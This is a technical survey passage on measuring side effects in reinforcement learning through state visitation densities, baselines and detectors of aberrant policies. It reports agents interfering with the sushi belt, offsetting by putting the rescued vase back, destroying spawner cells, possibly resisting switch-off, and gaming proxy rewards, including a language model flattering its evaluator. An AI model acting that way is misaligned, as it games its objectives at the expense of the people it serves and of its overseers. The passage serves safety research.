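The results so far assume that the reward can depend on the true state, but a robot often has only a camera image. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner argues that this makes the designer's job much harder. Suppose the reward for each possible image is how good a wise person judged it to be after long thought. Many different situations produce the same image, and no single score is right in all of them. A black frame might mean that the lights are off or that something covers the lens, and a picture of a tidy room might be a fake.

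Whether such a reward leads to good behaviour therefore depends on what the agent can do. A summary posted below the essay gives the example of an agent that is supposed to gather the blue blocks in a room and gets a reward for seeing blue. That reward might work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

Turner limits the argument to farsighted agents in environments they can only partly observe. In a fully observable environment with finitely many states and deterministic transitions, some Markov reward function makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. The argument also doesn't apply when people grade whole sequences of observations.

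The reward could depend on the hidden state instead of the image, but *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that such problems are in general unlearnable, even without irreversible mistakes. Two environments can produce the same observations and differ only in which hidden states are rewarded, and then the agent can't learn which one it is in from any amount of experience. Densities of images don't help either, because they leave out whatever the camera doesn't record, just as the density of positions left out the broken vase.

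### Replies in defence of rewards

Despite these results, a penalty can still protect a vase that the state records. A designer who knows one harmless way to do the task can also reward exactly that policy, since any single deterministic policy is expressible. The designer's problem in such cases is not knowing what could go wrong, and a more expressive kind of objective wouldn't supply that knowledge.

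If the state includes history, a reward function can express many of the other examples. When the state records which room the robot cleaned last, the designer can give a reward of 1 for entering the other room. The best policy is then to alternate between the rooms, which divides the trips evenly. A *reward machine* adds history systematically. It is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and sets the reward accordingly. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must collect ore and then take it to a market. It receives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, and nothing if it breaks the prescribed order or steps on a trap. The machine stores just enough history to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms still work.

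However, someone has to choose which parts of the history to remember. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on complete histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which rewards are enough. They allow policies to depend on the whole history of observations and the discount factor to vary from step to step. Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms for rational choice between gambles. The fifth is roughly that putting the same step before two outcomes multiplies the difference in their value by the discount factor.

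A defender of rewards can therefore ask which axiom a counterexample violates, and whether a sensible person would violate it. The even split violates *independence*, the axiom that mixing the same third option into two gambles should not change which is better. By this axiom, an owner who is indifferent between "always east" and "always west" should consider a coin flip between them just as good as either.

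If the owner is worried about carpets, I think the defender is right, because the owner cares about the wear within each run, and a reward with some memory can express that. But suppose two households each want the robot for the only visit it will ever make, and the owner wants them to have an equal chance. The owner now cares about the probability itself, which a reward can't express however much memory it has. We have to give up either the axiom or the preference for a fair draw, and the preference isn't obviously the unreasonable one.

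Another approach is to keep the rewards but let them change during training. This works for *convex* objectives, where the penalty for a mixture of two densities is never higher than the same mixture of their penalties. The squared imbalance between two rooms is convex, and so is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an expert's occupancy measure, an imitation learning example from *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026).

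Suppose the owner wants 70% of trips to go east, and the penalty is the squared distance from 0.7. Training proceeds in rounds, each with its own ordinary reward. The next reward favours the west room if the average share of east trips over the rounds so far is above 0.7, and the east room if it is below. If the robot goes east in the first round, the averages after the first five rounds are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.6. After ten rounds, seven of them east, the average is exactly 0.7. Each round is a standard reinforcement learning problem, and Mutti and colleagues describe convex problems of this kind as largely tractable.

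None of the ten policies from this training does what the owner wants, because each policy goes to only one room. The designer has to build a policy from the averaged occupancy measure, which here means going east with probability 0.7 on each trip. Picking one of the ten policies at random and keeping it would give the right density on average, but it would still ruin one carpet.

Given these replies, "cannot capture" is true only in a limited sense. With the state description fixed, one unchanging Markov reward can't make an even split the single best choice or hold a robot's trips through a ward to 30% of its total. Extra memory or a changing reward can handle most such requirements, so the main practical advantage of densities is that a designer can state a frequency directly. The limit on modal tasks is more serious for side effects, because "do not remove options" is supposed to work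 in buildings the designer has never seen, where a density fails for the same reason a reward does.

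## Estimating a density from an agent's behaviour

The densities in the earlier examples came from solving the flow equation, which requires known transition probabilities. Without them, a designer has to estimate the density from recorded behaviour. This is easy in a small state space, but harder when the states are continuous or the records come from a policy other than the one being measured.

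### Counting visits

With few states, one can run the policy N times and count its visits, giving a visit at step t the weight γᵗ:

d̂(s) = (1 − γ) (1/N) Σ γᵗ, summed over every run and every step t at which that run is in s

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same formula for state-action pairs when states and actions are both discrete. The data come from running the policy itself, and the result is a table with one number per state.

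The standard error of the estimated density is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Suppose a robot takes the vase-breaking route A in half of its runs. Each run contributes either 0.90 or 0 to the density of the broken vase, whose true value is 0.45. The estimate has a standard error of 0.045 after 100 runs and 0.0045 after 10,000. The runs must also be long enough, because with γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight, and covering 99% takes 459 steps.

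Counting visits to each state becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) divided each dimension into ten bins. This gives 1,000 cells for a simulated pendulum, whose state has three dimensions, and 10²⁴ cells for a simulated walking robot, whose state has 24. With the robot, the program ran out of its 64 GB of memory.

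### Fitting a smooth density

For continuous states, one can fit a formula to the recorded states instead. The simplest formula is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only one peak. If a robot cleans an east room and a west room, the fitted peak lies between the rooms, where the robot may spend hardly any time. A *Gaussian mixture* adds several bell curves, each with its own centre, spread and weight. With enough curves, it can approximate almost any continuous distribution.

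A *normalising flow* is an invertible function f, usually a neural network, that maps states to points from a simple distribution p. Training adjusts f to make the recorded states as likely as possible under

log d(s) = log p(f(s)) + log |det f′(s)|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around s. Both methods take a list of recorded states (weighted by γᵗ for a discounted density) and return a density at any state, even one that no run visited. But because the fit is smooth, it can put density inside a wall or blur a small cluster of unusual states into a big one nearby. A standard flow also needs continuous inputs, so a feature such as "vase broken" must be handled separately, for example with one flow for each condition.

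Kanervisto and colleagues wanted to compare thousands of policies by the states they visit, and the usual divergence between two mixtures has no simple formula. They borrowed a shortcut from speaker recognition. They first fit one mixture to the pooled states of all the policies. For each policy, they then move the centre of each bell curve towards that policy's own states:

new centre = α × (average of the policy's states in that curve) + (1 − α) × (pooled centre), with α = n/(n + 16)

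Here n is the number of the policy's states that the curve accounts for. The centre moves halfway when n is 16 and 6% of the way when n is 1. The list of new centres describes the policy. The distance between two policies is the sum of the squared differences between their centres, scaled by the weight and spread of each curve.

They tested this in five simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained three agents, saved 100 versions of each during training, and measured the distances between versions using 10 to 100 runs per version. Even with few runs, distances estimated with 64 curves were more stable than those from a single Gaussian or a classifier. Binned counts also worked well wherever they fitted in memory. A network that encoded whole runs did poorly and took four days on the walking robot alone.

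One criterion Kanervisto and colleagues used was whether the distances agreed with differences in return. This is a reasonable check that a method detects real differences between policies, but a measure of side effects has to separate policies whose returns are equal. They illustrate that case only in a small gridworld, where the distribution of visited states distinguishes two optimal policies.

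Their shortcut can also miss side effects. It moves the centres but not the weights, so it captures where a policy's states lie within a cluster but not how often the policy goes there. Suppose only one of two policies breaks the vase, and one bell curve covers only the broken-vase states. The pooled centre is already the average of that policy's states there, and the other policy has no states there to move it. Both policies keep the same centre, so the curve adds nothing to the distance between them. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that one can adapt the weights too, and anyone looking for side effects would need to do so.

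### Telling two policies apart

Often the designer only needs the ratio between two densities, such as the agent's and a trusted policy's. A classifier can estimate this ratio without fitting either density. The designer trains it on equal numbers of states from each policy to output the probability D(s) that a state s came from the agent.

Let p(s) be the agent's density and q(s) the trusted policy's. Among all the samples at s, the agent's share is p/(p + q), so this is the best possible output, and

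D(s)/(1 − D(s)) = p(s)/q(s)

If the agent spends 18% of its discounted time with a broken vase and the trusted policy spends 1.8%, the ideal output for "vase broken" is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.018), or about 0.91, which gives a ratio of 10.

In practice, a network outputs a number c(s), with D = eᶜ/(1 + eᶜ), and training minimises the sum over all states of

q log(1 + eᶜ) + p log(1 + e⁻ᶜ)

The derivative with respect to c at one state is qD − p(1 − D). It is zero exactly when D/(1 − D) = p/q. Since D/(1 − D) = eᶜ, the ideal c is log(p/q), the logarithm of the density ratio. The same derivation works for state-action pairs.

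This holds only for a fully trained classifier. Liu, Sun and Zheng examined the original code for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses such a ratio to penalise departures from a trusted policy. In a traffic simulation, the classifier's loss stayed at about 1.4. A classifier that always outputs 50% has a loss of 2 log 2, or 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing. With many more updates the loss fell below 0.2, but total training time rose from about 5 hours to 10 in the traffic simulation, and from 7 to 37 in a simulation of insulin dosing. A low training loss can also come from memorising the samples, so it helps to check the classifier on runs not used in training.

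Liu, Sun and Zheng also prove how fast the error falls with more data. Let n be the number of samples from each policy (or the smaller number, if they differ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average absolute error of the ratio, over the states and actions of the trusted policy, is at most

C √(κ + √(log(M/δ)/n))

M is the number of functions needed to approximate everything the network can represent, κ is the error of that approximation, and C is a constant. If κ is negligible, the error of the log ratio falls like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The proof shows that the classifier's loss comes within about n^(−1/2) of the best possible loss. The squared error of the log ratio is at most proportional to that gap, and taking the square root gives the n^(−1/4) rate.

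The theorem assumes independent samples, a network that can represent the true ratio exactly, and training that finds the lowest loss on the sample. It also assumes that the ratio lies between two fixed positive numbers. This last assumption excludes the most worrying side effects, because if the agent breaks vases and the trusted policy never does, the ratio is infinite.

The bound's constants are also large. For ratios between 0.1 and 10, M = 1,000, κ = 0 and 95% confidence, it guarantees an average error of 0.1 only after about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. Real classifiers surely need far fewer, so the theorem is informative about the rate but can't be used to choose a sample size.

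### Estimating from another policy's logs

The estimates so far require data collected by running the new policy. But a designer may want to know about the policy's side effects before running it, when the only data available are logs from an older policy.

One option is to reweight each logged run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. The weight is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5. The average weight stays at 1, but after 100 steps its variance is nearly five billion, so a handful of runs dominate the estimate. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem and proposed reweighting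 single steps instead of whole runs, using the ratio w(s) between the two policies' state densities.

They give the example of states arranged in a circle, where the old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same high probability. The weights of whole runs vary enormously, but in the long run each policy spends equal time in every state, so w is 1 everywhere.

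The method uses the flow equation to find w, the ratio of the new policy's density to the old policy's, without knowing the transition probabilities. Once the old density is multiplied by w, the density flowing into any group of states must equal the density there. Both sides are averages over logged transitions and starting states. Training adjusts w until the two sides nearly match, even for the group with the largest mismatch. The method needs the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must sometimes visit every state.

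Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed the need to know the old policy, so the logs can come from several unknown ones. Their starting point is that ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is the density of a state–action pair in the logs and n its density under the new policy, the best x is the ratio. Summed over all pairs, the quantity to minimise is

½ (average of x² over the logs) − (average of x under the new policy's density)

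The second average can be estimated without running the new policy. It is the normalised return that the policy would earn if x were the reward, which equals 1 − γ times the average value at the start. Nachum and colleagues therefore optimise a value function ν and calculate x as ν at one step minus γ times the expected ν at the next. This needs only logged transitions, starting states, and the actions the new policy would choose. The ratio must still be bounded, so the logs must include everything that the new policy does.

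That requirement is a serious problem for side effects. If no logged policy broke a vase, the logs contain no broken-vase states to reweight. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) uses one pretrained model of future visits to estimate ratios for a whole family of policies, with no new training for each policy. It sets the ratio to zero where the logs have no data. This is a sensible precaution when choosing a policy for a task, but when measuring side effects it would give an estimate of zero for any kind of damage missing from the logs.

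*Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (Huang, Chen and Jiang, 2023) uses a more useful convention for this purpose. At each step, it caps the new policy's density at a fixed multiple of the logs' density and carries only the capped part forward. The result is never above the true density, and matches it where the logs cover the policy well. If the capped densities at some step add up to 0.7, the missing 0.3 is behaviour for which the logs have too little data. A designer would then know how much of the behaviour is unknown, but not whether it includes a side effect such as a broken vase. The paper's guarantees require transition probabilities with a low-rank structure.

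### Behaviour measures that need no runs

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) measure behaviour without running the agent. They feed a fixed set of observations to the policy and average a function of the action probabilities it outputs. To measure tailgating, for example, they take observations in which another car is close ahead and average the probability that the agent does not slow down.

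In a driving simulator, they picked six observations in which steering left, steering right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later. Their collision measure is the average probability that the policy assigns to the crash-causing action in those six observations. The measure takes little compute, has no noise from the environment, and is differentiable with respect to the policy's parameters, so it could be used to trace which training data strengthened the behaviour.

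A density measures how often the agent gets into a situation, whereas these measures describe what it does once there. An agent could score high on the collision measure and never crash if it never drives into any of the six situations. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a policy's actions may be arbitrary in observations it never visits, and that the choice of observations can mislead. For example, a measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead would give a low score to an agent that always pulls out at 10 metres.

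### Rare events

If an agent enters a state in 1 of every 1,000 runs, 100 runs have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If no vase breaks in 100 runs, the probability of breakage per run could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 300 broken vases in 10,000 runs.

More sophisticated estimators have the same problem, because they learn from the same samples. Errors on rare states also barely affect a classifier's loss, so training does little to correct them. If the agent spends 0.1% of its time in states that the trusted policy never visits, outputting 50% for those states adds only 0.0007 to the loss, which starts at 1.39.

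Liu, Sun and Zheng looked for behaviour outside the trusted policy's range and found none in a pandemic simulation or in the insulin simulation. They suggest that the classifier may have been undertrained or unable to capture rare events. Another possible reason is that they evaluated each policy on only 20 runs in the pandemic simulation and 200 in the insulin one. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per run would be absent from 20 runs 98% of the time and from 200 runs 82% of the time.

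Combining a density with a behaviour measure can help estimate the probability of rare damage. Suppose the robot passes right beside the vase in 10% of its runs and then steps into it with probability 1%. In 100 runs it will probably break nothing. But those runs are enough to estimate the 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the designer can read the 1% directly from the policy. Multiplying the two gives a breakage probability of 0.001 per run, with a standard error of 0.0003. This works only if somebody has thought of the vase and the damage follows from an identifiable action. It would miss a vase that falls because the floor is slippery.

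### What happens in a single run

The density is an average over runs, so even a perfect estimate of it can't distinguish between very different sets of runs with the same average, as with the cleaning robots that wear out one carpet or both. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that every robot in one fleet breaks a vase on its first step, but someone replaces the vase one step later. Each run then has a broken-vase share of 0.09. In a second fleet, one robot in ten breaks the vase on its first step and nobody replaces it. That robot's run has a share of 0.90 and the other nine have 0, so the average is again 0.09. The difference between the fleets would matter a great deal to a household that owns one robot.

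One response that Mutti and colleagues consider is to optimise directly for a limited number of runs during training. The equivalent for measurement is to compute a density for each run and look at how the densities vary, including the worst one. This is simple with discounted counts. Mixtures, flows and classifiers usually pool the states from all runs, which discards the information about which states occurred together. Methods that use another policy's logs have the same limitation, because they avoid exploding weights by reweighting single steps instead of whole runs.

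## Choosing what to compare the density with

A density of 0.90 for "vase broken" doesn't prove that the agent broke the vase, because someone may have broken it before the agent arrived, or a child may have knocked it over later. To measure the agent's effect, a designer has to compare the density with a baseline. The usual baselines are the starting state, a world in which the agent never acts, a world in which it stops acting now, and the behaviour of a trusted policy.

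### The starting state

The starting state is the simplest baseline and takes no computation. The designer gives it a density of 1 and every other state a density of 0, so every later change counts as a side effect, including changes the agent didn't cause.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small gridworld modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't affect how fast it can get there. They trained agents with penalties based on reachability and attainable utility, two measures of what an agent leaves possible. When the baseline was the starting state, the agents took the dish off the belt, because that state could not be restored once the person had eaten it, and this behaviour is called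 *interference*.

A density comparison creates the same incentive. If the person eats the sushi after three steps and γ = 0.9, "sushi eaten" has a density of 0.9³, or about 0.73, compared with 0 in the starting state. The agent can remove the difference by preventing the meal.

### A world where the agent never acts

The *inaction baseline* is what would have happened from the same start if the agent had done nothing throughout. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

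But the inaction baseline includes any harm that the agent was supposed to prevent. In a second gridworld, a vase rides on the belt and breaks when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which they call *offsetting*.

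Suppose the vase would break after five steps if the agent did nothing. The baseline density of "vase broken" is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A robot that rescues the vase permanently differs from the baseline by 0.59. A robot that rescues the vase but then puts it back, letting it break after eight steps, has a density of 0.43 and differs by only 0.16. Both robots collect the reward, so a penalty on the difference favours the one that lets the vase break.

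Some offsetting is desirable, however. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door again, because the wind could knock over a vase inside. In their view, an agent should be free to undo what it did as a means to the task, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of completing the task, such as the vase being rescued.

One proposed remedy is to give the task reward for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent loses reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for new side effects, and that many tasks have no distinct finished state. The agent would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would keep receiving reward while it ran. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the effects of reaching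 the goal, and forbidding the agent to undo those effects while letting it undo others. How to extend this to tasks without a goal state is an open question.

Chaotic environments cause a different problem. Small disturbances grow quickly in them, so almost any action leads to a world very different from the one in which the agent did nothing. A penalty strong enough to prevent real damage then stops the agent from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of states, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent, instead of comparing two specific courses of events. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that did this.

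State visitation densities average over random outcomes. Suppose a robot's movements disturb the air, and a falling leaf lands on the left or right of a path with equal probability whether or not the robot moves. If we compare a single run with a single counterfactual run in which the robot stays still, the leaf lands on different sides half the time. But both densities give 0.5 to each side, so they don't differ. I think this is one of the best reasons to compare densities rather than individual states.

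### A world where the agent stops now

The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing on that step. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, that becomes the new default, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. In the sushi and vase tests of Krakovna and colleagues, agents avoided both interference and offsetting under all the penalties that used this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction.

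This baseline doesn't give a single density, because the comparison restarts at every step. At each step, a designer would have to compare two densities of future states, one following the agent's action and one following inaction. On the route through the vase, the difference in "vase broken" would be 1 at the first step, since the vase then stays broken, and 0 at every later step.

The comparison has to look ahead because some effects are delayed. When a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole on the next step. By the time it breaks, the default includes the breakage, because the vase would now break even if the robot did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both after its action and after the alternative. But an agent that never acts again in the simulation can't finish what it has started. Lindner and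 colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but can't prepare its landing. In the shopping example, the agent gets the full penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it.

Doing nothing is also not always safe. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. According to *SafeLife 1.0*, the agent might conclude that the least disruptive choice is to take its hands off the wheel. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

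### A reference policy

A trusted policy, such as recorded human driving, avoids the problem of a baseline that stops steering the car. It also does the task, so the baseline includes the task's intended results. If the task is to rescue a vase, for example, the intact vase no longer counts as a deviation. If the recordings come from the same surroundings, they also include what other people normally do there.

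The baseline also includes the reference policy's own side effects. If human drivers soak pedestrians at every puddle, the comparison won't flag an agent that does the same. This approach also requires a reference policy to compare against. Lindner and colleagues note that building a safe one from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible, and they consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

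### Distances for the two routes

In the earlier example, a robot could reach its goal by route A, which breaks a vase, or route B, which leaves it whole. Suppose the baseline is a robot that never leaves the start. Its density is 1 at the start, whereas each route has 0.10 there and 0.90 in states the baseline never visits. The total variation distance is 0.90 for both routes. Almost any useful behaviour would be far from this baseline, because the measure counts the robot's own movement.

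If the designer compares only the condition of the vase, the distances are 0.90 for route A and 0 for route B. A designer who hadn't thought of the vase could still find this difference by leaving out the robot's position and calculating a separate distance for every other feature in the state. But separate distances would miss effects that show up only in combinations of features.

Now suppose the baseline is a reference policy that takes route A in 1 run out of 100 and route B in the rest. Its density for "vase broken" is 0.009. Let p be the agent's density and q the reference policy's. Two common divergences are

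KL = Σ p log(p/q)

χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q

where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. For the vase on route A, p is 0.9 for "broken" and 0.1 for "whole", so

KL = 0.9 log(0.9/0.009) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.991) ≈ 3.9

χ² = 0.891²/0.009 + 0.891²/0.991 ≈ 89

| Baseline | Distance | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that stays at the start | Total variation, full states | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Robot that stays at the start | Total variation, vase only | 0.90 | 0 |
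| Reference policy | Total variation, full states | 0.89 | 0.009 |
| Reference policy | Total variation, vase only | 0.89 | 0.009 |
| Reference policy | KL, vase only | 3.9 | 0.009 |
| Reference policy | χ², vase only | 89 | 0.009 |

With the reference policy, even the distance over full states separates the routes, because the reference policy also travels to the goal.

The χ² divergence reacts most strongly to things that the reference policy rarely does. If the reference policy broke the vase in 1 run out of 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, χ² for route A would rise from 89 to about 899, and KL from 3.9 to 6.0, while total variation would barely change. This sensitivity helps catch unusual damage, but it makes the result depend on a small probability that is hard to estimate. Even at the 1-in-100 rate, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs of the reference policy contain no broken vase, and then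 the estimates of both χ² and KL are infinite. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids infinite estimates by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69).

KL also depends on the order of the two distributions. With p and q swapped, route A scores 2.2, and route B scores infinity because the reference policy sometimes breaks the vase and route B never does. The harmless route would then rank as more abnormal.

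None of these distances shows whether the agent is better or worse than the reference policy. An agent that breaks the vase in 2 runs out of 100, twice as often as the reference policy, has the same χ² as route B, 0.009. A small distance can also hide a problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a language model can adopt a flattering tone to please its evaluator while its overall KL divergence from the reference model hardly changes.

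### SafeLife

The 2019 benchmark *SafeLife 1.0* compares densities with an inaction baseline. Its world is a grid of cells that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. It gets three points for each live cell on a blue goal square, one point for each unwanted red cell it removes, and one point for reaching the exit.

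Other patterns, made of green cells, don't affect the reward. Many are so fragile that one extra cell beside them can destroy them. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep creating yellow cells at random, so the board changes even if the agent does nothing.

The side-effect score depends on what happens after the agent has finished. If the agent took t steps, the program simulates the board for another 1,000 steps without the agent. It also runs a copy of the starting board for t + 1,000 steps with no action by the agent. A square's green density is the share of the last 1,000 boards in each run on which that square holds a green cell. This gives one pattern of densities with the agent's actions and one without.

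The program then calculates the earth-mover distance between the two patterns. Moving a full cell's worth of density by x squares contributes tanh(x/5) to the distance, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and nearly 1 for fifteen. Adding or removing that much density contributes 1. The final score is the distance divided by the total green density in the baseline.

*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) gives the example of a board with seven stable green cells, four of which die after the agent places a cell next to them. The score is 4/7, or 0.57. An untouched board scores 0 and a board with every green cell destroyed scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the agent's actions cause many new green cells to grow.

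Unlike the discounted density d(s), these densities leave out the agent's position, count all 1,000 steps equally, and begin only when the agent has finished. Delayed damage therefore counts in full, and damage the agent has already repaired doesn't count. The estimates are also noisy. In the random yellow regions, two samples of 1,000 boards differ by about 0.1 even if the agent touches nothing. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of boards, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 100,000 boards.

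The first agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some also received a simple penalty, λ, for every cell that differed from the starting state. The results below are for levels with only stable patterns.

| Task | λ | Share of task completed | Green side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Creating patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
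| Creating patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Removing patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Removing patterns | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Removing patterns | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The penalty reduced damage, but the agents also did less of the task. Its effect was much worse on removal levels with spawners, where λ = 0.5 raised the score for yellow cells from 0.09, about the noise level, to 0.91. The agents were destroying the naturally growing cells to bring the board closer to its starting state, just as the restaurant agent took away the sushi. On levels where the only task was to reach the exit, a penalty of just 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

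In 2021, Burden and colleagues tested whether more training makes agents safer. They trained PPO and another common algorithm, deep Q-networks (DQN), for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, with no penalty for side effects. Going from 5 to 30 million steps raised the share of levels DQN passed from 4% to 30%, but it also raised DQN's side-effect score from 0.23 to 0.25. PPO's score fell from 0.32 to 0.24 by 10 million steps and stayed there. DQN had the lowest score after 5 million steps, when it passed fewer levels than an agent that moved at random. It had explored only about 7% of the board on average, so a low score can mean that the agent did very little.

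Other researchers had already trained agents on SafeLife with attainable-utility penalties in 2020. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers language-model agents that use software tools, and makes the same distinction between completing a task and leaving other things alone.

### Attributing a change to the agent

Comparing two densities measures the total effect of choosing one policy over another. It doesn't show which action caused a change, or whether the change happened because someone reacted to the agent.

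Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, look for the effects of single actions. They, too, reject doing nothing as the comparison. If an agent stands next to a bomb that is about to explode, doing nothing costs it health. Compared with inaction, standing still has no effect, although the agent could have avoided the loss by stepping away. They compare the result with a "normal" world instead:

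controlled effect = change after the chosen action − average change over the possible actions

Suppose an agent has four equally likely moves, and one of them breaks a vase. The normal change is then 0.25 of a broken vase, so the move that breaks it has a controlled effect of 0.75, and each of the other moves has an effect of −0.25.

Their Controlled Effect Network estimates this from observations. One branch predicts the next change without the action, and a second branch receives the action as input. Training makes the two predictions add up to the actual change and makes the first branch predict as much of it as it can alone, which leaves the second branch to predict the part that depends on the action. After training on 500,000 steps of random behaviour, the network could separate the agent's movements from those of a randomly moving spider. It also detected boxes the agent pushed and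 distant lights the agent switched on with a button. But the network compares only consecutive observations, so if a vase broke ten steps after the action that caused it, the network would not link the two.

*Look Back* (2026) uses a similar idea to improve learning. It trains a model to predict what would have happened under a different action. In its experiments, standard methods quickly got worse as the environment became noisier, presumably because they couldn't tell the effects of actions from luck. The method with the counterfactual model did best.

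Effects that pass through other people are harder to attribute. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient did badly, and recommending treatment E would probably have led to a better outcome. This doesn't show that E is the better treatment, because recommending E might have helped only by prompting the clinician to override it.

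To separate the two, they consider three worlds. In the first, the AI recommends E and the clinician responds naturally. In the second, which is what actually happened, the AI recommends C. In the third, the AI acts as in the second, but the clinician acts as in the first. The difference in outcome between the third and second worlds is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician.

In general, this quantity can't be calculated from observed data, however much there is. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it can be if each variable responds to random noise in a consistent order. In their tests, though, the estimates could be far off when they assumed the wrong order. In a simulation where the clinician trusted the AI fairly often, they looked at alternative recommendations that would very probably have saved the patient. For close to 40% of these, the part of the effect that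 passed through the clinician was above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means certain success.

For side effects, this separates a robot that breaks a vase from one that startles a person into dropping it. A designer should probably count the second case too, because otherwise an agent could avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage.

### Detecting aberrant policies

When nobody can observe the true reward, a trusted policy can also help to detect agents whose behaviour has gone wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this into a detection task called Polynomaly. They trained policies of different sizes on flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic and a pandemic. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed instead of commuting time. Larger networks learned to stop their car on the slip road so that the many cars on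 the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

One author labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic by its true reward, leaving out ambiguous ones. A detector takes a trusted policy and an unlabelled one, and has to give higher scores to problematic policies. The baseline detectors run the unlabelled policy and, at regular steps, measure the distance between its action probabilities and the trusted policy's in the same state. The score is either the average distance over the run or the largest distance minus the smallest.

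The main measure of success is the probability that a random problematic policy gets a higher score than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. In the pandemic simulation, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence got only 45%, while the range of the Hellinger distance got 88%. On the slip-road task, the same two detectors got 53% and 71%. Every detector got below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The samples are small, however. The pandemic task has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, or 42 pairs, so each pair changes the result by 2.4 percentage points.

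These detectors compare actions rather than visitation densities. As in the example of the two routes, policies can agree on almost every action and still spend most of their time in different states. The detectors also query the trusted policy in states it may never reach, where its actions can be arbitrary. A detector based on densities would avoid both problems, but it would need enough runs of both policies to estimate their densities.

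Later detectors use other signals. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes a detector that checks the reward itself for anomalies, such as sudden jumps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to find when in training a language model begins to exploit its reward. General-purpose coding agents often noticed reward hacking, but their estimates of when it started varied widely.

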